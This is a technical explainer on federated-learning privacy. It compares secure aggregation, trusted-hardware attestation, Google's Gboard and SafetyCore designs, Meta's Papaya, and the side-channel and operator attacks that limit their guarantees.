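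Bienstock and colleagues use secret sharing instead of encryption, with each cohort passing shares of the old noise to the next. Their proof covers malicious clients and a malicious server, as long as corrupt and dropped-out clients together make up less than about half of every cohort. At equal values of ε, their method was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier distributed-noise methods at predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts, and about 4 points more accurate on handwritten characters. With 64 clients per round, each client communicated 25.1 megabytes on the word-prediction task, compared with 16.2 for ordinary secure aggregation. The most accurate version needed 4.68 gigabytes.

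Correlated noise makes a Sybil attack more damaging because it can expose clients from earlier rounds, whereas with independent noise a cohort full of Sybils exposes only the honest clients in that round. The cohort in round 4 helps to handle z₂. If the server learns z₂, it can subtract it from the total in round 2 and obtain x₁ + x₂ exactly, even after those clients have left. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a related attack in which the server repeats a round with different Sybil cohorts and uses the correlations to uncover earlier noise. Clients cannot detect the repetition by themselves, because each cohort sees only its own round. Takagi and Hasegawa therefore place the noise in trusted hardware and have randomly selected clients audit its records. Google has also moved its keyboard training to trusted hardware, and *Toward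 provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports better accuracy at smaller values of ε than with the previous system.

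## What changes when the computation runs in trusted hardware?

A server responsible for adding noise can leave it out, and if clients add it instead, they can reveal it to the server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids both problems if the hardware works as intended, because the operator can't read or alter the program it runs on the server's machines. Meta uses TEEs only to add up updates, so the server still shapes what clients send. Google's newest system also trains the model in TEEs, so devices no longer compute updates.

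### How a device recognises a program

Attestation lets a device check which program is running on a remote machine. Eichner and colleagues describe how this works in Google's design, where the processor protects a whole virtual machine. The hardware hashes the first software to start, and each layer then hashes the next. The last program in the chain generates an encryption key pair. A signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer binds all the hashes to the public key.

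The device checks the signature, compares the hashes with those it accepts, and encrypts its data with the public key. The operator relays these messages but can't substitute its own key without invalidating the signature. The operator publishes source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same program, so outsiders can find out which code a hash represents. This assumes that the chip manufacturer does not collude with the operator.

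### Hardware that only adds

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, tested on nearly 100 million Android phones. As in ordinary federated learning, each phone downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and returns an update. An Intel SGX enclave, a small TEE, replaces pairwise masks. The phone expands a random 16-byte seed into a mask, then sends the masked update to the ordinary server and the encrypted seed to the enclave.

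Suppose three phones have inputs of 5, 2 and 9 and masks of 40, 70 and 25, with arithmetic modulo 100. The server receives 45, 72 and 34, which add up to 51. The enclave regenerates the masks from the seeds and returns their sum, 35, but only if enough clients have taken part. The server subtracts 35 from 51 and gets 16.

Sending the enclave seeds instead of full updates keeps it fast. Moving 20-megabyte updates from 1,000 clients into it would take about 6.5 seconds. Phones don't have to wait for each other, because they share no masks. This makes asynchronous training possible, which was up to five times as fast as synchronous training in Huba and colleagues' tests.

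But the enclave never receives the model. Its attestation covers the aggregation code, the length of the updates and the minimum number of clients, not the parameters that produced the updates. The security proof again takes the finished updates as given. In the attack on the one-parameter model, the enclave would correctly unmask the sum of −2, 0 and 0, and the server would learn client 1's gradient.

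Phones download the model's code and configuration along with its parameters, so a dishonest operator could also change the training program. Comparing models would be difficult because asynchronous clients normally hold different versions. Huba and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work.

### Rules attached to the data

In Google's design, a device verifies the attestation of only one program, a *key management service* that holds the decryption keys and controls which other programs may use them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes the production version.

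1. The device fetches the service's public key, its attestation and an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the data.
2. It checks that a public log contains both the policy and the service's software. It then encrypts its data and ties the ciphertext to the policy, so that nobody can change the policy later.
3. The operator stores the upload and eventually starts a processing program in another TEE.
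4. This program attests itself to the key service, which releases the decryption key only if the program matches the policy.
5. The program can release a readable result only after the key service has recorded that it used the data.

The policy also fixes the settings that matter for privacy. In an example from Eichner and colleagues, one program selects part of the data and another computes a noisy sum with ε of at most 1. Each may read the data only once, so the operator can't average out the noise by repeating the calculation. The key service stores its record of past uses with the keys, so an operator that restarts the service to erase the record also loses the keys, and with them access to the data.

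The public log is a *transparency log*, a list where anyone can see new entries and nobody can secretly remove one. The operator can't show auditors a strict policy while secretly giving one victim a lax one, because the lax policy must also appear in the log. An independent non-profit runs the log that Google uses.

The log exposes bad policies but does not block them, so an operator could publish a harmful policy and collect data before anyone reads the policy. Eichner and colleagues suggest that devices could also require an independent auditor's signature, but as of March 2025 the production system did not use this option.

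Time limits are weaker than limits on use. The keys expire, but a TEE has no trustworthy clock of its own, so the operator could keep uploaded data usable for longer by giving the key service an outdated time.

### Training after the upload

Devices could use this design to upload encrypted gradients, but the operator's parameters would still shape those gradients. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, in which devices instead upload encrypted training data once. The access policy contains the full text of the Python program that will train on the data. One TEE runs the program and passes work to others after checking their attestations. The gradients, the noise and the training loop stay inside these TEEs.

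In the earlier notation, a client now sends an encrypted copy of Dᵢ before training begins, instead of sending U(θᵢ, Dᵢ) in every round for parameters θᵢ that the server has just chosen. The operator can't use gradient suppression, because it no longer sends devices models to train. The hardware serves as the trusted party from the strictest joint definition, which receives the clients' data and releases only results that leak a bounded amount about it.

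Sybil clients also lose their main advantage, because the program generates all the noise. Even if 999 of 1,000 uploads are fake, the full noise hides the real one.

The new system also made training more efficient.

| Measure | Previous system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| Noise needed for the same privacy budget, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
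| Most rounds in which one device's data was used, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy budget of the English model in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Under the previous system, a phone had to be idle, charging and connected when the server needed it. For the Japanese model, 20.5 million available phones never received any work and 6.5 million never finished it. The new system collected its uploads in about six days and used all of them.

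Having the data in advance also reduces the noise. Hiding a person takes less noise when their data enters training less often and in rounds that are further apart. The program had 11.8 million uploads for the English model and used 6,500 per round, so over 5,000 rounds it could use each upload at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between uses. In the previous system, the gap could be as short as 561 rounds.

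The privacy budgets in the table are stated in zCDP, a version of differential privacy. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion gives an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. The old figure held only if Google added the noise honestly, whereas outsiders can read the new program.

The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. Daly and colleagues claim an improvement in their summary, but in their live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, the results were neutral for typing speed and for how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. The test therefore supports a threefold cut in the privacy budget at equal usefulness. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

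### What the operator can still choose

The program's text is fixed, but the operator can load other information when it starts, such as a model definition, initial weights, or a function that processes each user's data. None of this has to be public. Auditors therefore have to verify that the published program keeps its privacy guarantee whatever the operator loads.

This is possible if the program handles the loaded values in the right order. Suppose it applies a secret function f to one user's data, clips the result, and then adds noise to the sum:

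clip(f(θ, D₁)) + clip(f(θ, D₂)) + … + clip(f(θ, Dₙ)) + noise

As when clients add the noise, one user's contribution cannot exceed the clipping length, whatever f and the parameters θ are. Even if the operator loaded trap weights as the initial model, it would learn no more than the privacy budget allows.

The function must process one user at a time and keep no data between users. Eichner and colleagues explain that a function with access to many users' data could return many copies of one person's data. With 1,000 users and a clipping length of 1, that person's contribution could reach 1,000, compared with noise of 10.

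Auditors also have to check where the program gets its privacy settings. If the program read the noise level from a loaded file without checking the value, the operator could set the noise to zero. In Daly and colleagues' sample policy, the program contains a maximum privacy budget of 0.58 and stops if the calculated budget is higher. Auditors would need to confirm that this calculation uses the actual number of uploads and the actual amount of noise added.

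Some flaws are easy to miss. One of Daly and colleagues' listings, meant only to illustrate the programming interface, adds a random integer from −10 to 10 to a sum. Suppose the sum is 50 without a certain user and 51 with that user. An output of 40 proves the user is absent, and 61 proves the user is present. If the user is present, the program outputs 61 about 5% of the time, which is far too often for meaningful differential privacy.

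Cheu and colleagues describe a subtler mistake in a program that counts how many people belong to various groups. The program sets its noise level from the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per person. Alice belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator adds 82 fake people in one group and 17 in two, so the 83rd of the 100 values is Alice's and her number of groups determines the noise level. Because the operator knows all the other inputs, it can estimate the noise level from the output and infer whether Alice belongs to "embarrassing". Google's program prevents this by also calculating the percentile with differential privacy, on a separate part of the data.

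An operator could also shape the results by rerunning the program. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service's record allows it to resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. If it could resume from an earlier state, the operator could rerun round 200 and obtain that round's model again with fresh noise.

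The operator also writes the query that selects data on each device. The noise hides what a device uploads, but not whether it uploads anything. Daly and colleagues report that most available devices that did not upload had no eligible data. An operator could therefore write a query that only devices with a certain kind of data can answer, then see which ones upload.

### When the hardware leaks

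These guarantees cover what the programs release, but an operator can also watch them run. The operator assigns memory to the protected machine in blocks called pages and can make the machine pause whenever it accesses one. This reveals which pages a program uses, though not what they contain. Timing measurements on shared caches give finer detail. Intel, AMD and Arm exclude such *side channels* from their security promises and leave software developers to protect against them.

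In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google, studied this leak on AMD hardware, using code that Google deployed to discover new words for Gboard. In one attack on a simplified version, the target reports one of two web addresses, A or B, and the operator adds 99 fake reports of A. If the target also reports A, the program's table has one entry; otherwise it has two, and the loop that adds noise runs one extra time. The noisy output protects the target, but the memory accesses reveal the extra run. A simple classifier distinguished the two cases perfectly.

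Adding about 200 random dummy entries hid the number of runs, but memory accesses from the earlier counting stage still revealed the answer. Full protection would require a program to access memory in the same pattern regardless of its data, which can be slow.

Functions loaded by the operator are more dangerous because the operator can design them to leak. Zhang and colleagues tested one in a Google system for online advertising. The function changed blocks of memory in a pattern that encoded a user's data, and the host read the pattern at 497 kilobits per second without errors. This was not the Gboard system, but the leak shows the limit of the argument that any per-user function is safe. Clipping and noise protect only the output, and an auditor can't inspect a secret function for hidden signals.

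Intel's hardware has similar leaks. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) inferred what users typed to a language model inside a protected machine. Before the model can process text, a program looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the memory locations it visits reveal the text. All three Intel server processors they tested were affected. To prevent this, they propose a table whose access pattern is the same for every word. In a security notice about the research, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel describes the observation as architecturally permitted and recommends software protections like this one.

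Attestation can also fail. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret that AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors use to derive their signing keys. An attacker with this secret can forge attestations for any firmware version. A device that trusts these chips could then encrypt its data for a machine that offers no protection. Devices can refuse attestations from these chips, but only after someone has discovered the flaw.

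Eichner and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat model. Excluding physical attacks matters because a company that runs its own data centres has physical access to the machines it asks users to trust.

### Raw data leaves the device

The Gboard system also gives up keeping raw data only on clients' devices, which many people regard as the defining feature of federated learning. In a widely used definition from 2019, each client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new definition based on clients' control over their data and the programs that may use it. Under this definition, encrypted data can go to the server.

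Keeping data on the device protects it less than the old definition suggests. A dishonest server can combine gradient suppression with a crafted model to recover photographs that never left a phone. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that works as promised and runs a sound program protects people better than on-device training that sends updates to such a server.

But a hardware failure does more damage in the new system. If the Gboard key service leaked its keys, the operator could read the training data of millions of people directly. If Papaya's enclave leaked its seeds, the server could unmask individual updates but would still have to reconstruct the data from them. Gboard uploads also stay on the server until training finishes, which gives an attacker weeks to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

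### Adding without decrypting

Google uses a more cautious design for some simpler tasks. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced an analytics system for Android SafetyCore, a service that helps protect users from unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, and developers want to know how often the classifiers are right.

As in Willow, each phone sends a single encrypted report, and a small committee helps the server decrypt only the total, which here includes noise. The server does this work inside a TEE, but the TEE never holds a readable individual report, so an attacker who broke the hardware would find the individual reports still encrypted. Attestation adds evidence that the server is running the published aggregation program. Gascón and Raykova cite SNPeek and TDXRay as reasons not to rely on hardware alone.

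Simple statistics also give the server much less to manipulate. Suppose 1,000 phones each report 1 if a warning was correct and 0 otherwise, and about half report 1. The other 999 answers make the total vary by about 16, while the targeted phone's answer changes it by at most 1. Even without noise, a server that follows the protocol and considers both answers equally likely would guess that phone's answer correctly only about 51% of the time. A model update has thousands or millions of entries, and the server can choose parameters that reserve some of those entries for one client.

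A count can still reveal information about individuals. If the server could send each phone a different question, it could send all but one a question whose answer is always 0, and the total would then be the remaining phone's answer. Google also supplies the classifiers that the statistics measure. If a classifier were built to react only to one particular photograph, the count of warnings would show whether that photograph had appeared on any of the phones. The server would learn less in these ways if the question were fixed and public, every phone used the same classifier, and the total included enough noise.

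The SafetyCore protocol only adds numbers, so it can't simply replace the TEEs that train Gboard's models. Devices would have to go back to computing the gradients themselves, using parameters from the server.
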